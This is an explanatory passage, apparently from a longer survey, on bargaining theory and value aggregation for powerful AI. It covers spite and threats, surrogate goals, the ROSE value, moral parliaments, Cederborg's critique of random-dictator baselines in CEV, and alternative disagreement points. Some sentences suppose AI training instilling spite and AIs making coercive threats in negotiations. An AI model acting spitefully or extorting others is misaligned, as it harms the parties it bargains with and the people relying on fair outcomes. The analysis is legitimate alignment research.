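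A spiteful Ben may not need to bind himself to his threat. With a spite weight of s, he values Cora's loss of 5 units at 5s, so he gains from wrecking the telescopes, which loses him 1 unit, whenever s is above 1/5. In general, his weight has to exceed his own loss divided by hers. If he could do 50 units of damage by losing 1, a weight just above 1/50 would be enough. Technology that lets people do more harm for each unit they lose therefore makes weak spite more dangerous.

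Having more people has the same effect. The 50 people described earlier each mind Cora's gains with a weight of only 0.1. None of them would give up a whole unit to make her lose 5, because her loss is worth only 0.5 to each of them. But if they split the sacrifice equally, each would give up only 0.02 units, so together they could credibly make a threat that none of them could make alone.

Envy gives Ben a reason to wreck Cora's telescopes only if she would be ahead of him after the talks failed. He would have no such reason if failure left both with nothing. If it left her with 20 units and him with none, an envy weight above 1/4 would be enough to make him do it.

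Spite also makes the same threat more profitable. With s = 0.5, Ben gets about 67 of the 100 units without making a threat, and about 70 if he can wreck the telescopes. The threat gains him about 3 units, compared with 2 for a selfish Ben who has bound himself to carry it out, because a spiteful Ben would enjoy wrecking the telescopes and so needs a deal less.

Spite works as a commitment device only if other people know about it, since Cora won't make concessions to avert a danger she doesn't believe in. Macé and colleagues suggest that AI training could create pressure toward this kind of spite if it included many games like Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who refuses to swerve does best.

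### Spite and the risk of a fight

Bargainers can misjudge each other, so a threat can fail and do damage. Macé and colleagues describe harmful conflict as the result of a gamble in which each side weighs the reward of a tough demand against the risk that the other will resist. In their view, spite makes conflict more likely.

Suppose a fight over the 100 units would destroy 40 of them, with Ben and Cora equally likely to win the other 60. Ben can propose an equal split, which Cora will certainly accept, or demand 60, which might start a fight. A selfish Ben expects 30 units from a fight, so he should demand 60 only if he thinks the chance that Cora will give in is above two thirds. If he is spiteful, with s = 0.5, he still loses 20 units on average by fighting instead of splitting equally, but Cora also loses 20, which offsets half of his loss. He also gains more if she gives in, because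 she then gets 10 units less than in an equal split. He should now demand 60 if the chance that she will give in is above 40%. At s = 1, her loss from a fight fully offsets his, so he expects to lose nothing by demanding 60.

Macé and colleagues add that spite does not by definition increase the expected harm from conflict. If Cora knows that Ben is spiteful, she may give way sooner, which could mean fewer fights. They also worry that AIs that share human values might be too spiteful toward one another to join forces against an AI that doesn't.

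Spite can have deterrent value, so reducing it may have a drawback. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI with roughly human values seemed less spiteful, its rivals might offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know what determines the AI's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. They also think that reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to give the AI human values, and in that case a worse deal for the AI is not a loss for humanity. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

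These replies concern separate AIs that bargain with one another. They are weaker for a simulated bargain among people, where the procedure would have access to everyone's preferences and compute the settlement from them. If Ben overcame his hatred of Cora before the AI examined him, his share would fall from about 70 units to 50. He would be as satisfied, or nearly as satisfied, with this fair share as he would have been with the larger one had he stayed spiteful, but anyone who depended on his resources would have a reason to keep him spiteful.

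Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found that bargaining can also fail without spite, when agents have different standards of fairness. They trained AI agents separately and had them bargain in simple games where several divisions could seem fair. Agents that could adapt to another's standard cooperated much more often, but some failures remained because an agent that accommodates others more readily is also easier to exploit.

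### Threats against a moral compromise

Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise discusses how threats might spoil otherwise promising trades between people with different values. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

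Carrying out even a few such threats could do enormous damage. Suppose people used 99% of all resources to create good things and 1% to carry out threats. If each unit of harm counted as much as 100 units of good, the harm would slightly outweigh everything else. Forethought gives several reasons why harm might weigh so heavily. Some moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and others hold that there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be. Terrible things may also take fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. On a view that rejects all three reasons, carrying out a few threats would leave most of the value intact.

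Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, in which case they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. The essay concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it means giving up something else. It doesn't estimate how common threats would be, and its authors say they have not looked into the question deeply. Little has been published on it, partly because researchers fear that writing about threats will encourage people to make them.

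Alice is a strategic bargainer who has nothing against animals or Bob. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people trade without trusting one another but could also bind Alice to her threat. A law against making such contracts might stop her, although Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. If Alice were a sadist, the law would have to forbid the cruelty itself, because she wouldn't need a contract to make her carry out the threat.

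### Giving threats a harmless target

One remedy is meant to limit the damage when people carry out threats, without stopping them from making threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann suggested that an agent could adopt an extra goal for others to threaten. Suppose Cora comes to care about keeping a marble intact, and would give up as much to protect it as to protect her telescopes. If Ben would also lose 1 unit by smashing the marble, he can threaten it instead and expect the same concession. If the talks fail and he carries out the threat, Cora loses the marble but keeps her telescopes.

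This is a simple case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the original bargain would have turned out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* considers such changes for AIs, which might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations because they may be bad at bargaining even if they are capable in other ways.

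A selfish Ben loses nothing by switching his threat to the marble, but a spiteful Ben might, depending on what he wants. If he wants to frustrate Cora's wishes, whatever they are, threatening the marble may work as well, provided that she really cares about it. If he wants her to suffer, or wants astronomers to fail, smashing the marble is no substitute for wrecking the telescopes. With s = 0.5, wrecking the telescopes is worth 1.5 units to him, whereas smashing the marble would leave him 1 unit worse off. He would therefore have no reason to switch, and Cora would have no reason to believe him if he did.

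Other safe improvements can still work when spite is moderate. Instead of fighting over the 100 units and destroying 40, Ben and Cora could toss a coin, with 80 units for the winner and 20 for the loser. Each would then have 20 more than after a real fight, whether they won or lost. A spiteful Ben would dislike Cora's extra 20, but he would still prefer the coin toss if his spite weight were below 1. They would have to bargain as if failure would lead to a real fight, because otherwise the milder penalty would encourage them to demand more. The marble fails even with weak spite because it protects Cora without saving Ben anything.

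### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Another remedy is to stop threats from affecting the settlement. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that under the formula for Ben's share, threatening Cora with a harm she would pay $1,000 to avoid earns Ben $500 if the harm would cost him nothing. The formula therefore rewards people for finding worse ways to hurt each other.

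Diffractor blames the assumption that having more options can never leave a player with less. This is also one of the conditions Nash used to derive his threat game. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If he had a steering wheel, his opponent could insist that he swerve sometimes. Similarly, Cora might reasonably pay someone who could not help hurting her, but that gives her no reason to pay someone who could choose not to hurt her.

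Diffractor first suggests that the disagreement point, which is what the parties would do if the talks failed, should be a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which neither party would gain by departing alone. A game can have many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. This requirement rules out a selfish Ben's threat to wreck the telescopes, since he would rather not spend a unit on it. It does not rule out the same act by a spiteful Ben with a weight above 1/5, who would do it for its own sake.

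One reader objected that counting only sincere threats gives people an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, since a selfish person could gain by coming to want to harm the other side if talks fail.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, only Ben can act and Cora can only pay. Ben then gets as much as he could have by acting only to please himself, and Cora keeps the rest of the gains from cooperating. If Ben is selfish, the most he can get alone is zero, so Cora pays him nothing. If s = 0.5, wrecking the telescopes is worth 1.5 units to him. Each unit she pays is also worth 1.5 to him, because he enjoys her loss as well as the payment, so she has to pay him 1 unit to leave the telescopes alone. The table shows what she pays under each rule.

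| Ben's spite weight | Nash's threat game | Counting only what Ben would really do | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Under Diffractor's first suggestion, the payment jumps from zero to 2.5 units as Ben's weight passes 1/5. The ROSE payment is always smaller than in Nash's game, but it rises gradually from zero as Ben's hatred of Cora grows, so he can still profit from hating her.

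When both parties can act, the ROSE value is calculated as if they moved in a random order. The first mover takes as much as possible while leaving the other no worse off than if the other had simply looked after their own interests. The second mover then proposes the plan with the largest total gain, gives the first what they could have taken, and keeps the rest. Each party's value is their average result over the two orders. Giving people buttons that destroy one another's utility, without any loss to themselves, does not change the result. Some strategic threats still work, such as one that would spoil every choice open to Cora except the one Ben wants, but the amount Ben gets by making the threat depends on what he stands to gain from that choice, not on how badly Cora would suffer.

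Cora might prefer to concede nothing on principle. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and the philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier objected to settlements that reward the side better able to make threats. If Ben is selfish and nothing binds him to carry out his threat, Cora loses nothing by refusing. If he is spiteful, with s = 0.5, she loses 5 units by refusing, when she could have satisfied him by conceding 1. Refusing could still be a sensible policy if it discouraged other people from cultivating hatreds, but it would not change what Ben wanted.

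Treutlein also notes that whether a deal is extortion or fair trade depends on the assumed default outcome. If the default is what Ben would do if left to himself, a spiteful Ben offers Cora a service when he agrees to spare her telescopes, but if the default is that nobody harms her, he is extorting her. The ROSE value uses the first default, so it resists empty threats but rewards sincere ones.

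When the parties can't pay each other, several agreements may satisfy the ROSE conditions. Each is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss whose winner chooses any outcome that wouldn't make the other walk away. That minimum is reassuring if both people are selfish. But if Ben's favourite outcome includes harm to Cora and she has no way to walk away, the chance of that harm in the coin toss lowers the minimum she is guaranteed, even if he never threatens her.

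## Random-dictator voting and the power of people who want others harmed

Cora is in a weak bargaining position if a coin toss might let Ben decide everything, even if he never threatens her. A moral parliament of people would put everyone in a similar position, because its delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will settle the vote. Bostrom and Ord included the lottery to stop majorities from ignoring minorities. In 2023, Cederborg pointed out that it also gives power to anyone whose wishes the others fear.

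### Why the delegates expect a lottery

Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, and all of them would mildly like an AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg uses this example against AIs that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, a standard test of voting rules which requires that an option wins if it would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. The majority's favourite would win every such vote by 51 to 49, so the AI would hurt the minority, even though the majority barely cares and the minority would give up almost anything to prevent it.

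A government that persecuted half its citizens would ordinarily risk civil war, so a majority that only mildly wanted the persecution would not think it worth the risk. A powerful enough AI could remove that risk.

The parliament restores the risk in the delegates' minds, because they believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The majority's delegates now think the minority's favourite option has a 49% chance of winning, and that option will take no account of their wishes if they have ignored the minority's. Cederborg expects them to back down at once.

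Newberry and Ord favour the rule partly because it prevents this kind of tyranny. It also encourages everyone to look for compromises that each party likes almost as much as getting its own way, until no one would strongly mind any ballot the imagined lottery could draw. The lottery is imaginary because a real one would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone had rejected, but members of a real parliament would eventually notice that they were being deceived about it.

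Without any deals, each delegate would vote for their own favourite. The imagined lottery would then be what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator point, where each party's favourite option has a probability equal to that party's weight. Newberry and Ord avoid the term "random dictator" because, after bargaining, a ballot may be for a compromise instead of what one voter wanted most. But the delegates judge every compromise against the lottery they would face without it, so the prospect of a dictator affects the terms even if they all vote for the same compromise.

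### The fanatics and the heretics

Cederborg first set out the problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The post assumes that every person has a delegate who represents their interests perfectly. It also assumes that the parliament votes only once, on what AI to build next, which avoids the circular preferences that can arise over a series of votes. These assumptions are generous so that the flaw can't be blamed on poor engineering.

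A tiny number of people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics. They want the AI to inflict the worst punishment that a very capable AI could devise on all heretics, because they sincerely believe that heretics deserve it. That is their first choice, but they would give up a small chance of it for a large chance of some lesser punishment.

Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. They have few votes, but they think even a few have some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates think so too, and since they can't cancel those votes, they can only try to persuade the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else.

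The fanatics agree to vote for the lesser punishment if most of the heretics do the same. The heretics' delegates accept, because the heretics would rather suffer the lesser punishment for certain than run even a small risk of the maximum one. When the AI counts the votes, the lesser punishment wins by a large majority.

The heretics have made this concession to escape a danger that did not exist. The option with the most votes always wins, so the fanatics would have lost if the heretics had all voted for the same decent future. The delegates' false belief in a lottery protected 49% of the population from the rest in the first example, but here it leads nearly everyone to vote for their own punishment.

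The lesser punishment could still be severe. Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics, and that for the heretics a good future is worth 1 and the maximum punishment is worth −1,000,000. The lottery is then worth about −9,999 to the heretics, so they would accept any certain punishment less bad than that. If the AI could devise something ten times worse than the maximum punishment, they would accept a lesser punishment about ten times worse.

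According to Cederborg, the only limit on the lesser punishment is that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In the post's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

This is the worst that the heretics would accept, and they would try to negotiate something milder. The argument also requires that their utility can fall very far. With 1% fanatics, the heretics would refuse a lesser punishment if it were more than about a hundredth as bad as the maximum. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for them, and the lesser punishment is close to it, they would prefer the lottery. Cederborg thinks it is very safe to assume that a capable AI could find something far worse than the example, but this is a judgement about both AI and human values that the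 thought experiment can't prove.

Cederborg does not claim that the outcome is objectively bad. Someone who hated all of humanity would see nothing wrong with it, and someone who only wanted a powerful AI as soon as possible would not care. Cederborg addresses the argument to everyone else, because they could be among the heretics.

Removing the imagined lottery would take away the fanatics' power, but then a united majority of 51% could again do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg would keep the parliament but have it ignore hostile preferences about a person unless that person agreed to have them counted. Others would change what the delegates expect to happen if the talks fail.

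### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in the 2023 note he added to Arbital's outline of CEV. He describes the problem in terms of spoilants, who sincerely prefer what is worst for others, and a condition he calls negative skew. People's utility functions have negative skew if an enemy can harm them much more than a friend could help them with the same resources. In his example, an enemy can produce −100 units of utility with resources that a friend could turn into at most +1.

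Suppose that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves. For the other 99%, Hell is worth −100, Heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0. If one person drawn by lot decided everything, the 99% could expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

For the 99%, the lottery is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would rather let the spoilants have all the resources, as long as the spoilants did no harm with them. Yudkowsky concludes that such a group could "steal the entire future".

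The spoilants are a small minority with strong feelings, like the opponents of animal cruelty in Arbital's outline, but their power comes from how strongly everyone else feels about what the spoilants want.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use a random-dictator baseline. He added that people who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, were not smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not attempt it anyway.

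### How much the spoilants would get

Yudkowsky's calculation shows how much the spoilants could demand before the others would prefer the lottery. How much they would get depends on how the parties divide the gains from a deal, and Newberry and Ord do not specify that division. One possible rule is the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by population.

The following model is only an illustration, does not come from Yudkowsky or Cederborg, and makes some strong assumptions. Everyone is either a spoilant or one of the others, and everyone within a bloc wants the same thing. A deal gives the spoilants control of a share y of all resources, which they may use only harmlessly. This is worth y to them and reduces the others' payoff by y. Hell is worth 1 to the spoilants and −k to the others. The others' Heaven, in which they control everything, is worth 0 to the spoilants and 1 to the others.

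Write p for the spoilants' share of the population. In the lottery, the spoilants can expect p, and the others can expect (1 − p) − pk. A deal therefore gives the spoilants a gain of y − p and the others a gain of p + pk − y. The weighted Nash solution makes this product as large as possible:

(y − p)ᵖ × (p + pk − y)¹⁻ᵖ

The result, unless it exceeds the whole stock of resources, is

y = p + p²k

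The two gains always add up to pk, the chance of Hell multiplied by how bad it would be. The spoilants get the p they expected from the lottery, plus a fraction p of this total. The table shows what happens when they are 1% of the population.

| How bad Hell is for the others (k) | What the lottery is worth to the others | Most the spoilants could demand | What the spoilants get |
|---|---|---|---|
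| 1 | 0.98 | 2% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | Everything | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | Everything | Everything |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the spoilants would get only 2%, even though they could demand everything. This is twice their share of the population, so wanting to harm others still benefits them. They would get everything only if Hell were at least 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition under which a moral theory with very little credence completely determines the outcome, which can happen when failure to reach agreement would be disastrous according to the majority theory. Their condition gives the same threshold here.

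The table also shows a pattern that Cederborg's 2025 essay describes without a formula. Someone who wants to inflict minor harm can ask only for something minor in return, and the more harm people want to do, the more they can ask for.

A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 post thought the problem would also arise with five people and two goods, such as cake and spanking, if one person were sadistic. Suppose that sharing the whole cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −10. The lottery is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of them, so they would give up the whole cake to avoid it. The formula gives the sadist 60% of the cake, three times an equal share.

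Different assumptions could make the results much worse. The model gives each person the same weight, which greatly favours the larger bloc. If each bloc instead sent a single negotiator of equal standing, the 1% would get 51% of all resources in Yudkowsky's example.

The model also assumes that the spoilants would value harmless control of everything as much as Hell. If they valued it only a tenth as much, they would get 11% of the resources. If they valued it only a hundredth as much, they would give up their chance in the lottery only in exchange for all the resources. No amount would persuade people who cared only about making others suffer.

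If such people value a punishment in proportion to its severity, they would give up a 1% chance of Hell only for a guaranteed punishment at least a hundredth as severe. In Yudkowsky's example, this would leave the others at −0.01, no better off than with the lottery. The small figures in the table therefore apply only to spoilants who would accept something harmless instead.

### Objections

Very few people want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, and this matters a great deal in the model because the extra resources that spoilants get grow with the square of their numbers. If they were one in 10,000 people and Hell were 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, they would get only 1% more than their share of the population. They would get everything only if Hell were about 100 million times as bad. Their rarity therefore protects everyone else well if there is a reasonable limit to how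 bad Hell could be. Cederborg's thought experiment sets no such limit, so its fanatics can be very few.

People can also cause this problem without hating everyone. Suppose that 10% of people want Hell for one small, despised group and are happy for everyone else to have Heaven. With k = 100, the lottery is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 to each member of the group. To avoid the lottery, they would accept a guaranteed outcome nine times as bad as Heaven is good, even though most people wish them no harm. If Macé and colleagues are right that hatred of particular groups is more common than generalized spite, this case is more worrying than the case of the fanatics who hate everyone.

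A defender of CEV could reply that the delegates represent what people would want on reflection, and that reflection would cure most fanatics. In one of Arbital's examples, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but might change their mind after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations. If reflection cured 99% of the fanatics in Yudkowsky's example, only one person in 10,000 would still be a spoilant. But the bargain would give the most extra power to the people whose hatred was strongest after reflection, so reforming the average fanatic would not be enough. It is uncertain whether any fanatics would remain, and Cederborg's thought experiment assumes that some do.

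Another possible reply is that future minds need not have negative skew. Evolution may have made the worst suffering more intense than the greatest happiness, but people who could redesign their minds might correct this. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the spoilants could demand at most 2% of all resources, and they would get 1.01% in the model.

However, a spoilant who became dictator could have the AI create minds that were especially capable of suffering instead of using the improved ones. The delegates would also judge Hell by the values of the people they represent, and some of those people may think that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering. Those people would have negative skew even if future minds could feel as much pleasure as pain.

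A powerful majority would probably also refuse to bargain with spoilants at all. In real negotiations, people compare a deal with what they could get by force, and 99% of the population might prefer to suppress the other 1%. This is a good reason to expect governments to reject the parliament if they understood how it worked. But inside the parliament, delegates can only vote, and a majority of any size cannot take away the spoilants' votes.

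The objection therefore protects people only if someone notices the flaw before the AI is built. According to Cederborg, Arbital's outline dates from 2016, seven years before Yudkowsky added his note.

### From one person's moral theories to billions of people

Bostrom and Ord designed the parliament for one person unsure which moral theory was right, and in principle the same flaw exists there. Cederborg accepts that if one theory required hurting another as much as possible, it would dominate the parliament. But it would be very surprising if someone believed in such a theory while also taking seriously the theories it targeted. Among billions of people, however, some will certainly want to hurt others.

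A theory can also win concessions by accident. Suppose Kira gives 1% credence to a theory on which all life should end, because life contains suffering. On most of her other theories, this would be a catastrophe, and their delegates would concede a lot to remove even a 1% chance of it. But delegates can only vote for things Kira could actually do, and she is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. A parliament deciding what a superintelligent AI should do would have far worse options to vote on.

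Newberry and Ord think one strength of the parliament is its resistance to fanaticism, where a theory gains control just because it assigns enormous stakes to decisions. Such a theory gets no extra delegates for doing so. This protection doesn't stop spoilants, who get their power from how much is at stake for everyone else.

Cederborg finds a similar difficulty with another way of combining moral theories, which rescales each theory's utility function to have the same variance (a measure of how widely its values are spread) and then adds the functions up. If an AI combined people's utility functions this way, someone who wanted exactly one outcome and considered all others equally worthless would have an enormous advantage. Most people like many outcomes almost as much as their favourite and consider many others almost as bad as the worst. The single-minded person has the same total variance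 concentrated on one outcome, so rescaling gives that outcome a huge value.

With ten options, this hardly matters. The single-minded person's favourite would be worth about 3.3 more than each alternative, while someone with evenly spread preferences would have a gap of about 3.1 between best and worst. But the single-minded person's advantage grows with the square root of the number of options. If an AI could choose among 10²² possible futures, that person's favourite would be worth about 100 billion more than any other. The combined opposition of eight billion people with evenly spread preferences would total at most 28 billion, even if they all considered it the worst possible future.

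## Other rules for what happens if talks fail

Spoilants get their power from the lottery, so an obvious remedy is to change what the delegates expect if they don't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose the disagreement point based on whether it leads to sensible bargains. A designer could also restrict what the delegates may vote for, or replace the bargain with a vote or a sum.

### The worst outcome for each party

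Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a disagreement point the "anti-utopia point" if it gives each party the lowest utility it could get from any available option. The parties' worst outcomes need not be possible together. If Ben and Cora are dividing a stock of resources, for example, the worst outcome for each is that the other gets everything, and these can't both happen.

Under this rule, ordinary spite gains Ben nothing. When failed talks left both parties with nothing, a spite weight of 1 brought him 75 units out of 100. Now his fallback is that Cora has the whole stock, which he would hate, and this weakens his position by exactly as much as his spite had strengthened it. The product of gains becomes (1 + s) × b × (1 − b), which is largest at an equal split for any value of s. An envious Ben also gets half.

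Spoilants do much better. In the earlier model, they made up a share p of the population, and Hell was worth −k to everyone else. With the lottery as the disagreement point, they got p + p²k of all resources. With the anti-utopia point, they get

y = p × (1 + k)

or everything, if this exceeds the whole stock. When they are 1% of the population and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, they get everything, compared with 2% under the lottery. The others now bargain as if Hell were certain to follow a breakdown, when the lottery gave it only one chance in a hundred.

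Another rule looks for each party's worst outcome only on the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason for this, since adding an option nobody would choose should not change the result. In the model, the rule removes the threat. The spoilants like harmless control of everything as much as they like Hell, and everyone else greatly prefers harmless control, so Hell is not on the frontier and the spoilants get only their 1%. But if the spoilants like Hell even slightly better, no alternative is as good for them, so Hell returns to the frontier and they get everything again. A designer could hardly rely on a rule whose result depends on such a small difference in the spoilants' preferences.

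### The world without the AI

If the disagreement point is a world in which the AI does nothing, nobody has to make concessions to avoid Hell. If that world is worth nothing to either bloc, the spoilants get their 1% however bad Hell would be.

Ordinary spite, however, keeps its full effect, because the division that gave Ben 75 units assumed this kind of baseline. The division also depends on who is already badly off. If Cora would have 20 units without the AI and Ben none, she gets 60 of the 100 units from a selfish Ben and 40 from a Ben with a spite weight of 1. If she would also have none, she gets 50 from the selfish Ben and 25 from the spiteful one. Her poverty therefore loses her 10 units when Ben is selfish and 15 when he is spiteful. She loses more to a spiteful Ben because he already enjoys her poverty and wants compensation for giving that up.

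The effect is stronger if Ben is already harming Cora. Suppose he keeps her in prison and loses nothing by it, while prison is as bad for her as losing 40 units. If Ben is selfish, he gets 70 of the 100 units for agreeing to a deal that frees her. If his spite weight is 1, he gets all 100, and she gains only her release. Anyone who expected this rule would have a reason to take prisoners before the AI was switched on.

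People who are content with the present also do well in the bargaining, as do people who would not mind a disaster. If the world without the AI were heading for a catastrophe, someone whose faith welcomed the end of the world could hold out for large concessions. The AI would have to forecast what would happen without it, and the designers would have to decide how far ahead it should forecast.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

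The same baseline can limit the options. The delegates would still expect a lottery if talks failed, but they could vote only for Pareto improvements on the world without the AI. Since Hell would make its victims worse off, no winner of the lottery could choose it.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects that this leaves the delegates with nothing to vote for. Among billions of people, whatever a powerful AI did would make someone worse off, even if it did nothing.

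The problem can arise with just two people, a fanatic and a heretic. The fanatic thinks an AI that can punish heretics has a duty to do so, and he would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The heretic would rather have no AI than be punished. Whether or not the AI punishes the heretic, one of them is worse off than with no AI. Heretics already go unpunished without the AI, but the fanatic still objects to handing the future to an AI he considers wicked.

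The argument fails if the fanatic would accept an AI they disapproved of in return for enough other benefits. Fanatics and heretics trade with one another today, which suggests that many fanatics would. Reflection might also change a fanatic's mind. But these replies have to work for every fanatic, because a single one who refuses any trade and cannot be persuaded can block every plan that spares the heretics.

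Milder envy or spite also leads people to veto more deals. Suppose Ben and Cora have 10 units each, and the AI could create another 80 for them to share. A selfish Ben would accept any division that left him with at least 10. If he is envious, with α = 4, he vetoes anything that leaves him with less than about 46 of the 100 units, even though 40 would make him four times as rich as he is now. If he is spiteful, with s = 2, he vetoes anything that leaves him with less than about 63.

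Envy is easier to satisfy than spite. If the AI gives everyone the same amount, the gaps between people don't change, so even the most envious people are better off. But if everyone minded the total gains of everyone else, a spite weight of about one eight-billionth would be enough to rule out any improvement in a population of eight billion, including this one.

If no improvements were available, the AI would presumably do nothing. That is far better than Hell and resembles what Yudkowsky wanted where people disagree, but it gives up whatever good the AI could have done. Designers might be tempted to ignore any veto that its holder wouldn't drop for any payment.

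In that case, the most powerful people would be those who hated others strongly but would still agree to a deal if their own share were large enough. In a group of 100 dividing 100 units, someone who minded each unit that others got nine times as much as he valued a unit of his own would receive 90 units, leaving about a tenth of a unit for each of the others. If he hated them too much to accept any deal, the others could proceed without him, and he would lose the veto that protected him from them.

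### Votes and sums

Requiring only a majority would remove these vetoes, but the united 51% in Cederborg's example could then have the AI hurt everyone else, even if that majority only mildly wanted it to. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of voting and agency, has proposed a version of the Condorcet criterion in which people choose among lotteries over outcomes. According to Cederborg, this doesn't help the minority, because the winning lottery gives the majority its favourite outcome with certainty.

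The example depends on the majority agreeing about everything, including who gets what. If its members also wanted resources for themselves, 49 victims in a group of 100 could offer two of them resources worth far more to them than the mild pleasure of watching people suffer. The cruel plan would then lose a one-on-one vote against that offer, and there might be no option that beat all the others. A larger majority would be harder to break up, since ten victims would have to win over 41 people.

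Cederborg thinks extrapolation could make united majorities more of a concern, especially if many people turned out to value sharing the majority's values. Envy could also unite a majority. If most people were like Ben and a few were like Cora, who lives three times as long on the same resources, an envious majority would vote to shorten the longer lives if it lost nothing by doing so. Even very weak envy would be enough, because a vote does not measure how much anyone cares.

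Adding up utilities does take strength of feeling into account, but the AI first has to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Giving each person's utility function the same variance gives control to anyone who values exactly one outcome (see the previous section). Cederborg finds the same flaw in two related ways of rescaling. This person's power comes from valuing only one outcome, not from wanting harm, and would be the same if that outcome were pleasant for everyone. The danger is that nobody can predict what someone so unusual would want.

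Rescaling also weakens people who have a lot to fear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who gives out grants and divides his credence between two moral theories. On one theory only humans matter, and on the other all sentient animals do. These are his options, with their value on each theory:

| Grant | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
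| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the theories equal credence. If the first three grants are the only options, equalizing the variances and adding up the results favours eradicating the disease. The rat experiment is worse than eradicating the disease on both theories, so adding it as an option should make no difference. But adding it increases the variance of the theory on which animals matter. Equalizing the variances then shrinks that theory's preferences among the first three grants to about a seventh of their former size, and the total now favours the cash grant, which is the best option if only humans matter.

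A powerful AI could choose among a vast number of horrors, and including each one as an option would give the people who dread it less say over everything else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only along the Pareto frontier. That would exclude the rat experiment, but not a horror that some spoilant liked best. The designers would also have to decide how to count options, since the variance depends on how many versions of each outcome are on the list.

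Cederborg traces all these failures to one cause: nobody has a meaningful say over the AI's goals for them. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Dave and the others agree about everything else, and changing him would have no side effects. Cederborg argues that any AI that does what the group wants would change Dave.

A vote or a sum would produce this result, but a bargain that started from the world without the AI would leave Dave alone unless he agreed to the change. Cederborg would not describe such an AI as doing what the group wants, so the argument is partly about definitions. But it does show that Dave is protected by having control over what happens to him. The Pareto rule gives him that control, but also a veto over everyone else's life.

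### Baselines that exclude harm

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) models a person's moral theories as traders in a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. If it makes no deal, it spends that share as it likes. In one example, Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Without a deal, half of her savings would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories would rather she bought mosquito nets to prevent malaria, so they agree to spend all the money on those.

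A bargain among people could also start with an equal share of resources for each. But if spoilants could use their shares to create small Hells, the others would face a Hell built with 1% of all resources instead of a 1% chance of Hell. In the earlier model, these are equally bad for them. Property rights protect Cora only if they limit what other owners may do to her.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed such a limit in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He rejects starting a bargain from the outcome of people's interaction without any cooperation, which the economist James Buchanan had favoured, or from Harsanyi's threat point, at which each side carries out its threats. His alternative, which he calls the proviso, bars people from making themselves better off by making others worse off. Nobody should start the talks in a worse position than if the parties had never interacted.

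Cora would therefore bargain as if she were free, even if Ben had imprisoned her, and a selfish Ben would get 50 units instead of 70. His threat to wreck her telescopes would also gain him nothing, whether he was bluffing or really wanted to do it. The proviso is stricter than the rules Diffractor proposed, which still reward sincere threats. It does less for people whose misfortunes are nobody's fault, so if Cora was poor before she met Ben, she would still start the talks poor.

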